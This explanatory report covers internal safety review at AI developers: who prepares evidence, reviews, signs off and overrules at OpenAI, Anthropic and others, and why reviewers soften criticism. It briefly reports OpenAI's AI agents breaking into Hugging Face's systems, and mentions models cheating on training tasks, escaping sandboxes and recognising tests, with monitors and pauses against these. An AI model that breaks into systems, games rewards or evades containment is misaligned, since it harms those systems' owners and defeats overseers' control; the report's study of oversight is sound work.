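# Internal Safety Review and Sign-off at AI Developers, and the Independence of the Reviewers

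## What is an internal safety review, and who signs off at AI developers?

In an internal safety review, an AI developer's own staff assess whether a model, test result or safeguard is safe enough for the next step, such as further training, use by employees or public release. Leading AI companies began publishing rules for these reviews in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The rules began as voluntary promises, but some now have legal force because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

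Outside organisations test some models, but much of the testing stays inside the companies, as Kumari observed in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The people who judge a model are therefore mostly colleagues of the people who built it. Reviewers often know the builders personally, depend on them for information and will need their help on later projects. These ties might make a reviewer more lenient than the evidence warrants. Researchers have studied that possibility in government departments, audit firms and inspectorates, but there is little direct evidence from inside AI developers, and most of what the public can see is the written procedure.

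### One model's way through review

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants its own engineers to start using it for programming, with access to the company's code and the internet. The researchers who trained the model are the author team, meaning the unit whose work is under review. They assemble the evidence, or an evaluation team does so with their help. The evidence includes tests of what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and tests of whether it stays within its instructions. It also includes a description of the safeguards, such as a monitoring program that reads the model's actions and raises an alarm.

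Reviewers then read the file and comment. They may question whether the testers tried hard enough, because a low score can come from a harmless model or from a poor test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026, allows for this by treating a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Reviewers may also comment on the safeguards, for example by asking whether the monitor catches anything beyond the cases its designers had in mind.

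The author team responds to the reviewer's comments by running another test, changing a safeguard or arguing that the reviewer has misunderstood. Probably most comments end in a conversation between colleagues who will keep working together, and leave little trace. If the two sides cannot agree, someone escalates the dispute to a more senior manager. Eventually a person or committee with authority approves or refuses the next step. Sign-off is the recorded approval that the company needs before it can take that step. A committee of the board of directors may also look at the decision, before or after it is made.

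Before the approver reads the file, the author team has chosen much of the evidence and the reviewers have chosen which doubts to record. Even an entirely independent approver can therefore base the decision on a file in which others have played down the concerns.

### Who can stop the next step

"The safety team reviewed it" can describe very different powers. An adviser gives an opinion, and the company may go ahead regardless. Some reviewers can raise a blocking objection, which stops the next step until someone resolves or overrules it. An approver must sign off before the next step can happen.

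If a reviewer says nothing, a training run goes ahead when the reviewer holds only a veto, but waits when the rules require their sign-off. This difference matters when a reviewer has doubts but would rather not annoy a colleague. With only a veto, they can comfortably let the matter go, whereas a sign-off rule requires them to put their name to an approval they don't quite believe in. Many would still sign, but the record would at least show who did.

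The power to overrule can also be used either to release a model or to stop one. A chief executive who can overrule a reviewer's objection can release a model the reviewer would have stopped, while a board committee that can overrule the chief executive's approval can stop a release that management wanted. Companies often describe a board's role as "oversight", but the word alone doesn't establish whether either power exists. It may mean only that the board has a right to hear about decisions, possibly after the company has acted on them.

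### Independence on paper and in behaviour

Structural independence depends on who a reviewer reports to, who sets their pay and budget, and who can appoint or remove them. An outsider can assess it by reading the rules. Behavioural independence is the reviewer's actual willingness to report what they judge to be true, no matter who it displeases. When behavioural independence fails, the result is soft criticism, which is milder or rarer than the reviewer's own judgement of the work would warrant.

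A reviewer can have structural independence without behavioural independence, or the reverse. She might report directly to the board and have a budget that no product manager can touch, yet need the author team's engineers to explain the test logs, hope to join that team next year, and be an old friend of its leader. An organisation chart would show none of these ties. Another reviewer might be a researcher inside the author team, with a bonus that depends on the launch, who writes to the chief scientist that the safety tests are worthless. He has a great deal of behavioural independence but no structural independence. Companies sometimes get people like him, but they cannot plan on it, which is the main argument for putting protection into the rules.

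The two kinds also require different evidence. Anyone can check a reporting line if the company publishes it. Checking behaviour requires comparing what a reviewer thought with what the reviewer wrote, and no published policy contains that comparison. The company documents that follow, and the scores that outside raters give to published safety frameworks, are therefore almost entirely evidence about structure.

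### Safety cases as a condition for the next stage

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. For an AI training run, the top claim might be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company's own computers. The supporting argument might be that the model cannot leave its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and that a monitor would catch it in time if it did. The evidence would include the company's own attempts to break the sandbox and measurements of how often the monitor misses something.

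A safety case gives a reviewer many more points to challenge than a test threshold does, where the reviewer checks whether a number is below a limit. It also leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who wants to avoid a quarrel will find it easier to call a weak argument adequate than to misreport a number.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and, as The Indian Express'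 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, do not extend to internal use or public release.

The technical part of such a case must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, the company checks its training data and fixes exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. It also tracks whether models recognise that they are being tested, and sets thresholds at which this would block progress. For containment, staff repeatedly attack the sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model. They also store transcripts of the model's actions where nobody can edit them, which lets a critic consult a record that the author team cannot alter.

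The procedure for reviewing the safety case is more unusual. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must write a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Because the criticism is assigned, nobody has to volunteer for it. How well this works will depend heavily on who picks the dissenter and whether the dissenter's own team will later need a favourable review from the people it is criticising.

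The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists them as the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Several vetoes protect better than one only if the leaders judge independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three leaders would notice and raise a given flaw half the time. At least one would object in seven cases out of eight if they judged independently, but in only half the cases if two of them followed the third.

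A second problem with the list is that an executive who answers for a training run may also be one of its reviewers. The guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this accountability extends to performance reviews. IT之家 gives the head of research and the research vice-president as examples of such leaders. The accountability is useful because it gives the author team's side a reason to take safety seriously, but it adds little independence to the review.

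One of the rules works without a reviewer. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically, so no employee has to displease a colleague by stopping it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" system, which OpenAI has built since, that can halt further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command.

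Another of the September rules applies after approval. If someone finds a new problem that would undermine the safety case, such as a security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

### OpenAI: advice, a leadership decision and a board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version (April 2025), is the basic document on model release. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI commits not to release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

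At OpenAI, the reviewing body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to release. Although the group's members are senior, the leadership signs off and may approve or reject their recommendation.

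The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law, adds a duty to document the company's reasons for accepting a model's remaining risk, taking account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, those of outside experts. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A later critic can then check whether any of those conditions has occurred without reopening the whole decision. OpenAI still has a good deal of discretion, since it describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

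It is harder to find out who sits on the Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a newsletter article of April 2025, noted that the Preparedness Framework did not name the members, though a spokesperson said that a staff member named Agarwal had been leading the group. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell how many members manage teams whose models come up for review.

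The Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of OpenAI's structure. The Foundation says the committee's remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the commercial company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Paul Christiano, who came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has since joined. The outside chair and the power to delay releases give the committee real structural independence from management. It still relies largely on management for information about particular models, so the September guidelines give it access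 to the safety cases themselves. For European purposes, the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the same risks.

These arrangements have been changing since the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening safeguards at all stages of training, partly because of that incident and partly because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, though in mid-November Kumari still described OpenAI's evaluations as running under that framework.

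Also in August, OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The source is the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, so it deserves some caution. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May still gives a "Head of Preparedness" the right to propose changes, but if the OECD entry is right, the team named in that title no longer exists. Moving the work need not weaken it, but if the new groups also build or ship models, some reviewers will have moved closer to the author team.

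The most recent general account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The step from research to internal deployment may matter as much as public release. OpenAI now keeps frontier models off the live internet during training. IT之家 reports that once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

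At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all its protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. It does not name the reviewers, but says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Read literally, this makes the advisory group's part in a stage review optional, which is weaker than its standing role in advising on releases under the Preparedness Framework, though the wording may just be loose. In November, OpenAI also wrote that it had introduced safety cases, whereas in September it was still describing what developers should do. It added that it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The procedure can therefore stop a release, but OpenAI does not say whether a reviewer's objection did so in this case.

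OpenAI has also agreed to admit embedded assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to non-public material.

### Anthropic: two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's rules, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

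At Anthropic, internal experts make the assessment and draft the report. The company then asks staff for comments, including on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually consults trusted outsiders. The report and all internal and outside comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with training and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that has a say in choosing Anthropic's directors.

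The comments accompany the report, so a critic's words can reach the board even if the drafters disagree with them. Anthropic also promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees. However, none of these readers can block anything. Commenters advise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and the board is normally notified afterwards.

The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model is acceptable because other developers' models already pose similar dangers. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so the officer may well help decide whether the argument's role is "major", and therefore whether the decision is still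 the officer's to make.

The officer also approves relevant decisions on development and deployment, oversees the policy and its resources, checks large contracts for compliance with it, and receives reports of violations. Staff can instead report violations to another executive who does not answer to the officer, and if the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The governance section of the policy does not say who the officer reports to, who can dismiss the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Requiring both of them to sign is a real check if either can refuse, but a weaker one if the chief executive sets the officer's pay and can replace the officer, which the policy leaves open.

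Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. For some powerful models that only employees use, it has 30 days after reaching a similar judgement to publish the analysis. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic then reviews its internal deployments since the last one and assesses whether those decisions appear reasonable. In such cases, the approval required before deployment is the Responsible Scaling Officer's. The wider review comes later, when critics can correct the record but not prevent the deployment.

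The standard that reviewers apply has also changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced much of this and separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that a given danger is under control, which is close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic's promise to delay its own work until it has such an argument applies only under certain conditions, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

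The change considerably affects how reviewers can object. Under the older rule, a critic could point to a missing required protection, but now a critic more often has to contest the judgement that benefits outweigh risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that final judgement together. Anthropic says it made the change because one company's pause may achieve little while less careful developers carry on. That may be a good reason, but the outcome still depends more than before on the candour of the people involved.

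Anthropic requires outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. Its procedures for internal drafting and comment set no such conditions, and the financial one could hardly apply to employees, who depend on the company for their income. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy, but does not assign them to internal audit, a function inside a company that checks whether risk controls work and reports to the board.

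### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind uses councils for sign-off. Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, the company would draw up a response plan when tests showed a model approaching a "Critical Capability Level", a level of ability at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further protection. Corporate governance bodies would then review and approve the plan. The framework gave as examples the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. That wording gives a council the power to approve the plan, not just advise on it, but leaves open which council would do so. METR was working from version 3.0 by December 2025, and it remains unclear who sits on the councils now and to whom they answer.

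The clearest public commitments from Meta, Microsoft and xAI concern when they would stop developing or releasing a model. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the danger. Microsoft grades a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical and uses the grade in decisions about safeguards and deployment. xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks. METR found that all three companies' policies include conditions for halting a release, but only Meta's and Microsoft's include conditions for halting development.

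A condition for stopping is only as reliable as the person who declares that the company has met it. Benchmarks leave less to dispute, but someone still chooses the benchmark and decides whether the test was fair.

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's published procedure doesn't address the point. "Unconfirmed" means that the company may have settled the point in a newer or fuller document.

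| Developer and step | Who prepares the evidence | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule | To whom the reviewer reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | Company teams; unconfirmed which ones since August 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Safety and Security Committee oversees and, by OpenAI's 2024 statement, can delay a release | The group advises the leadership; the framework does not name its members |
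| OpenAI, frontier reinforcement learning (September 2026 guidelines) | Training team | A dissenter from another team, then senior leaders | Head of research or research vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | Unconfirmed; the Safety and Security Committee has access to the safety case | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, Risk Report and the decisions that follow | Internal experts | Other staff and usually outside experts, by comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk analysis plays a major role; otherwise not stated | Not stated for the Responsible Scaling Officer |
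| Google DeepMind, response plan (February 2025 version) | Unconfirmed | One or more councils | One or more councils | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

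## Why would a reviewer soften criticism of a colleague's work?

Suppose a reviewer at one of these companies thinks the tests of a model's monitoring program prove very little. She writes that the team might extend them in a later version, and the launch goes ahead. She may have softened her criticism because the team will review her own unit's work next month, or because she needs the team's engineers to send her the logs. She may like the team's leader, or own shares that will rise after the launch. She may dislike telling tired people that they have wasted three weeks, or she may have convinced herself that the tests were adequate.

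A softened comment looks the same in the file whatever caused it. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause can be useless against another, and a company can often identify it by looking at when reviewers stop softening their criticism. The evidence comes from auditors, students, laboratory subjects and users of online marketplaces, so it gives little idea of how strong each pressure is inside an AI developer.

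### Units that review each other

Two units that regularly review each other's work can fall into mutual forbearance, where each overlooks the other's faults without any explicit agreement. Each unit only has to notice that the other was lenient last time and expect that any objection it raises will draw one in return. This is reciprocity, which means treating others as they have treated you, or as you expect them to.

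A simple game, with invented numbers, illustrates when such an arrangement lasts. At each meeting, each of the two units reviews a faulty draft by the other and either presses an objection or lets the fault pass. When a reviewer presses, it gains b, perhaps in credit from management or a clear conscience, and the author loses d, a larger amount, in rework and delay. Each unit gets 0 if both let the faults pass and b − d, which is negative, if both press.

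Now suppose that both have been letting faults pass, and one unit considers pressing. It would gain b today, because the other unit still lets its draft through. After that breach both press for ever, so every later meeting costs the first unit d − b compared with the old arrangement. The two meet in any given later round with probability p. They also discount the future by a factor δ, so a loss in the next round counts δ times as much as a loss today, a loss in the round after that δ² times as much, and so on. The expected cost of the breach is therefore:

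p · (d − b) · (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = p · δ/(1 − δ) · (d − b)

Forbearance lasts if the immediate gain is no larger than this cost:

b ≤ p · δ/(1 − δ) · (d − b)

With δ = 0.9, the fraction δ/(1 − δ) equals 9, which gives the following results.

| Illustration (δ = 0.9) | b | d | p | Expected cost of a breach | Does forbearance last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The units meet in one round out of ten | 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Yes |
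| They meet in one round out of twenty | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.35 | No |
| The reviewer gains more by objecting | 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | No |
| The objection also costs the author more | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| A further unit joins in the punishment | 2 | 5 | 0.05 with each unit | 2.7 | Yes |

With b = 2 and d = 5, the units need to meet only about once every thirteen rounds for forbearance to hold. The threat of retaliation is credible because a unit gains b by pressing, whatever the other unit does. Forbearance is more likely to break down when people expect to leave soon and care less about later rounds. If δ falls to 0.8, the loss from a breach in the table's top row drops from 2.7 to 1.2, and pressing becomes the better choice.

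The condition does not include harm to outsiders. If the fault would expose a million users' passwords, neither unit's payoff changes, and forbearance is as stable as it would be for a trivial slip. Severity can affect the outcome only through what the units themselves feel or expect. A reviewer who has a conscience, or who expects credit for catching a dangerous flaw, has a higher b, and at b = 3 forbearance is no longer stable. But a serious objection also tends to hurt the author more, for instance by delaying a launch. If d rises to 8 at the same time, forbearance remains stable.

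The arrangement is more stable when other units also punish the objector. At p = 0.05, it fails if only the injured unit retaliates. If a second unit that the objector meets just as often also retaliates, her expected loss from objecting doubles and silence is again the better choice. A reviewer might then hesitate to criticise even a team that she'll never deal with again. This requires the other units to hear about the objection and take the author's side. If they admire the objection instead, b rises and gossip encourages candour.

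This shows only that forbearance can last once it exists. If two units expect each other to object from the start, both will keep objecting indefinitely, and the game doesn't show which pattern is more common.

If reciprocity softens the reviews, the softness should fade when future dealings become unlikely, for example because management is about to disband one of the units. A unit should also go easy on a team that reviews its work but be strict with an equally friendly team that never does.

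The nearest experimental evidence comes from Airbnb, where guests and hosts rate each other. As Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* explains, Airbnb used to publish each review as soon as it was submitted, so whoever wrote second could answer praise with praise or criticism with criticism. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, tested hiding reviews until both sides had written. Retaliation and reciprocation fell, and so did ratings, which suggests that some of the earlier praise had been part of an exchange. Prompted by similar patterns on eBay, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, found in laboratory experiments that changing how feedback flows can make it more accurate.

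A guest and a host may never meet again, so the Airbnb result concerns reciprocity within a single exchange rather than in a long relationship between two units. Candour may also achieve less than people expect, since Fradkin and colleagues found that the more honest ratings did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor offers crowd out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

### Why one-way review leaves dependence in place

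A company could end reciprocity by making review one-way. If the safety unit reviews the training team's work but the training team never reviews the safety unit's, the training team has no draft on which to retaliate. In the game, the reviewer then gains b by pressing a criticism and loses nothing later, so the reviewer stops holding back whenever b is above zero.

The training team can still make the reviewer's life difficult. It can answer slowly when she asks about a strange test result, give her experiments low priority on shared computers, or tell her about a new model a week before launch instead of a month. If this treatment makes her worse off by c at each later meeting, she does better to stay silent when b ≤ p · δ/(1 − δ) · c, which is the old condition with c in place of d − b. With p = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and b = 2, a loss of about 2.2 per meeting is enough to keep her quiet. The training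 team doesn't have to threaten her, since she can work out what an annoyed team might do.

If a reviewer softens criticism because she depends on colleagues for what she needs to do her work, we would expect her to be gentler with those colleagues than with teams whose models she can test herself. Giving her direct access to the logs and her own computing budget should then make her franker, even if her personal relationships don't change. The tamper-proof transcripts in OpenAI's September guidelines would help if reviewers can open them without asking the author team.

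Dependence can also reduce criticism even when reviewers are willing to give it. A reviewer who never receives a log can't object to what is in it. She hasn't softened her criticism, because her comments match her judgement, but the file shows as few objections as if she had.

Auditing is a close parallel, because a company's managers have traditionally hired and paid the outside accountants who check its books. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that clients are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report, which gives auditors a reason not to write one. They concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether this fear lowers audit quality. They add that a large audit firm may be able to survive losing any one client, while the career of the partner in charge depends on keeping it. Similarly,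 a safety unit could have a secure budget while its individual members are much less secure.

### Friends, careers and shares

If a reviewer goes easy on a colleague because they are friends, she would probably still do so after moving to a unit that needs nothing from him, and she would probably become stricter with his old team once he left it. Neither would make sense if she were protecting her access to logs.

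Shared identity applies more widely, because the reviewer only has to see the author as one of her own group. Moore and colleagues point to experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even when the experimenter had set up the groups on a trivial basis. In others, even a superficial tie to one side of a dispute led people to read ambiguous information in its favour. At an AI developer, the group could be the whole company, especially when it faces competitors and outside critics. Comparing the reviewer's treatment of different teams at the company would not reveal this leniency, but it would show up if she judged a rival's model more harshly than her own company's on the same test results.

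Career interests lead a reviewer to please whoever can influence her next job, whether or not she likes them. Moore and colleagues report that auditors at all levels often take jobs with the companies they audit, and argue that an auditor who hopes for such a job is no longer independent. An AI safety reviewer who softens her criticism for similar reasons should become noticeably franker as soon as she signs a contract elsewhere, while one who softens it out of kindness to friends would not.

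A reviewer who owns shares in the developer has an interest in the launch itself, so she has the same reason to go easy on strangers in another office as on the people at the next desk. The effect should be strongest before a large commercial release and absent for a research model that will never earn money. Owning shares could also make her stricter, because a disaster would destroy their value. Moore and colleagues, writing about audit firms, doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh immediate rewards. The problem seems at least as hard for a reviewer who may have sold her shares before anything goes wrong.

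Auditing standards forbid partners to invest in the companies they audit, but the rule has been hard to enforce. Bazerman and Lowenstein report in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers regularly broke it, even though it was unambiguous and they knew regulators would be checking. A safety reviewer paid partly in shares of the company whose work she reviews would break such a rule.

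### Reluctance to give bad news

People hesitate to give others bad news, and often withhold it. Psychologists call this the mum effect, a term that *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) traces to work by Rosen and Tesser in 1970. It can occur even when people have no relationship with the recipient and no stake in the outcome. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities and counted how many the finders returned. Cards with good news for the recipient came back more often than cards with bad news in every city except Madrid, but only when the message was important. This is discouraging for safety review, though returning a stranger's postcard is very different from reviewing a safety case.

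The effect doesn't seem to require friendship either. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) describes an experiment with 165 pairs of women, in which one gave the other good or bad news. The reluctance appeared in both friends and strangers, with no significant difference between them.

People are generally more willing to pass bad news to an uninvolved third party than to the person it concerns, a pattern associated with the mum effect. A reviewer influenced by it might be blunt with her own manager but vague with the team whose work she reviewed. If so, she should soften her criticism much less when someone else will deliver it. Using a messenger would make no difference if she softened it because she was worried about her shares.

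Whether anonymity would help depends on why people keep quiet. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* quotes two explanations from the psychologists Bond and Anderson. Messengers may feel real discomfort at another person's distress, or they may feign reluctance so as not to look callous. An anonymous reviewer has no reason to feign reluctance, but she can still feel bad about upsetting a colleague.

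Dibble tried to separate these motives. He asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result, and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text message or by email. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to tell averaged 5.4 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass, regardless of how the friend asked. Reluctance correlated much more strongly with fear of distressing the friend than with fear of blame, and it did not correlate significantly with fear of looking bad. These results favour private discomfort as the explanation, but the experiment with friends and strangers, which observed actual behaviour, fitted self-presentation better. It is therefore still unclear how much anonymity would help.

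Dibble also cites an earlier study in which people passed on bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than face to face. A company might therefore get franker criticism if reviewers write their comments before they meet the author team. *Keeping mum in clinical supervision* (Scarff, Bearman and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers have since discussed the effect in performance appraisals and reports on failing projects, among other settings. These two may be the closest workplace parallels.

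### When the reviewer believes the mild version

Moore and colleagues think it is less common for a reviewer to know that the tests were poor and choose not to press the point, as in the cases so far. They argue that most professionals never notice the pressures that gradually slant their conclusions, a process they call "moral seduction". People look for evidence that supports the answer they want and examine other evidence more critically. When they have to justify themselves to someone and know what that person wants, they also tend to shift their views towards it.

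In this case the reviewer's judgement itself has shifted, so strictly speaking she isn't softening her criticism. Her private notes would match her official comments. She can have complete behavioural independence and still be wrong in the author team's favour. Anonymity and protection from dismissal would change nothing, because she isn't holding anything back.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they are paid to. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to an expert valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents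 at $9.8 million.

The agents underestimated how much their role affected their estimates. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, yet the two groups' estimates were nearly $8 million apart. Whether agents received a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or a chance of future business made no significant difference. In a further experiment, spending a few minutes getting to know the client made no significant difference either, but such a short conversation is a poor test of whether friendship matters.

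These agents began as advocates, but safety reviewers normally don't. The result therefore applies best to a reviewer who helped design the safeguards she is judging or has already defended the model to outsiders. A separate experiment with 139 professional auditors is closer to ordinary review and found a smaller effect. In deliberately ambiguous cases, the auditors approved a company's accounts 29% of the time when told that the company had hired them, and 21% when told that an investor had. Nobody's real job or fee was at stake, so an actual employer's influence could be stronger.

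Even a slight bias toward leniency can grow if each approval makes the next one easier. Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor might tolerate an accounting practice at the edge of the rules one year, then accept something slightly beyond the edge the next year to justify the earlier decision. In the third year he approves a clear violation, and by the fourth he is helping to cover it up. They offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An AI reviewer who accepted thin monitoring tests for the last model would likewise find it awkward to reject them for this one. If so, leniency should grow with the reviewer's record of approvals, and a newcomer should object to things the old reviewer no longer notices, which is one argument for rotating reviewers.

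Nelson, another scholar, did not accept these researchers' conclusions about auditing and argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their reply concerns what to do while the evidence is incomplete, so a reader can accept it without believing that the bias is large.

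### The case for mild criticism

A reviewer may soften criticism because she wants the fault fixed, and mild criticism is sometimes the better way to achieve that. An author who feels attacked may defend the old test instead of writing a new one. The reviewer can word her objection gently without weakening it, as long as she records plainly that it blocks the next step. But the approver may see only the gentle wording and treat a suggestion to extend the tests as optional.

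A reviewer may also let small faults go so that people listen when she finds a large one. Until she finds a serious fault and presses it, her record will look just like that of a reviewer who has become lenient out of habit.

A more ambitious argument is that teams disclose more to reviewers they trust. A training team that expects fair treatment may show the reviewer an embarrassing transcript long before the formal review, while a team that doesn't may hand over only what the rules require. Suppose a model has ten faults. A feared reviewer might see four and get them all fixed, while a trusted reviewer might see nine, let three go, and get six fixed.

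There isn't much evidence that closeness makes a reviewer more candid. Dibble cites research suggesting that close friends can be more forthcoming with bad news because they want to protect each other, but that research concerns what a messenger tells a friend, and the experiment with friends and strangers didn't find that friends were more forthcoming. Moore and colleagues acknowledge the related argument that people with ties to an organisation often know the most about it. For example, an audit firm that also advises a client may understand the client's accounts better. They still judge many such conflicts of interest harmful, and cite studies in which audits got worse the longer the auditor had worked with the client.

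The effect of trust depends largely on what the reviewer does with what she learns. If trust improves the review, author teams should report more faults early and fix more of them, even as formal objections become rarer. If objections become rarer and nothing else changes, the reviewer is more likely to be holding back criticism.

### Rival units

Some units compete with each other for promotions, credit and computing resources, so their members have little reason to be gentle with a rival's work and may criticise it too much. The theory of such rivalry mostly concerns a different problem, the refusal to share work. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) models a person who controls a project and can keep it, hand it to a partner or share it. Both people benefit from the total output, but they also compete for a prize, such as a promotion, and sharing gives the partner a chance to win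 it. A turf war occurs when the first person keeps the project although the two together would gain more by sharing.

Raising the prize at first makes people work harder, but beyond a certain point it causes turf wars. Moderately productive people are the most likely to start them. Highly productive people can share and probably still win the prize, while the least productive share because they would achieve little alone.

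Herrera and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 192 people, keeping the total reward constant while varying how much of it depended on competition. When 80% or less of the reward depended on competition, moderately productive participants kept the project to themselves at most 8% of the time. At 95%, they did so 84% of the time. Pairs earned about 31% of the maximum joint payoff under those conditions, compared with 89% where the model predicted collaboration.

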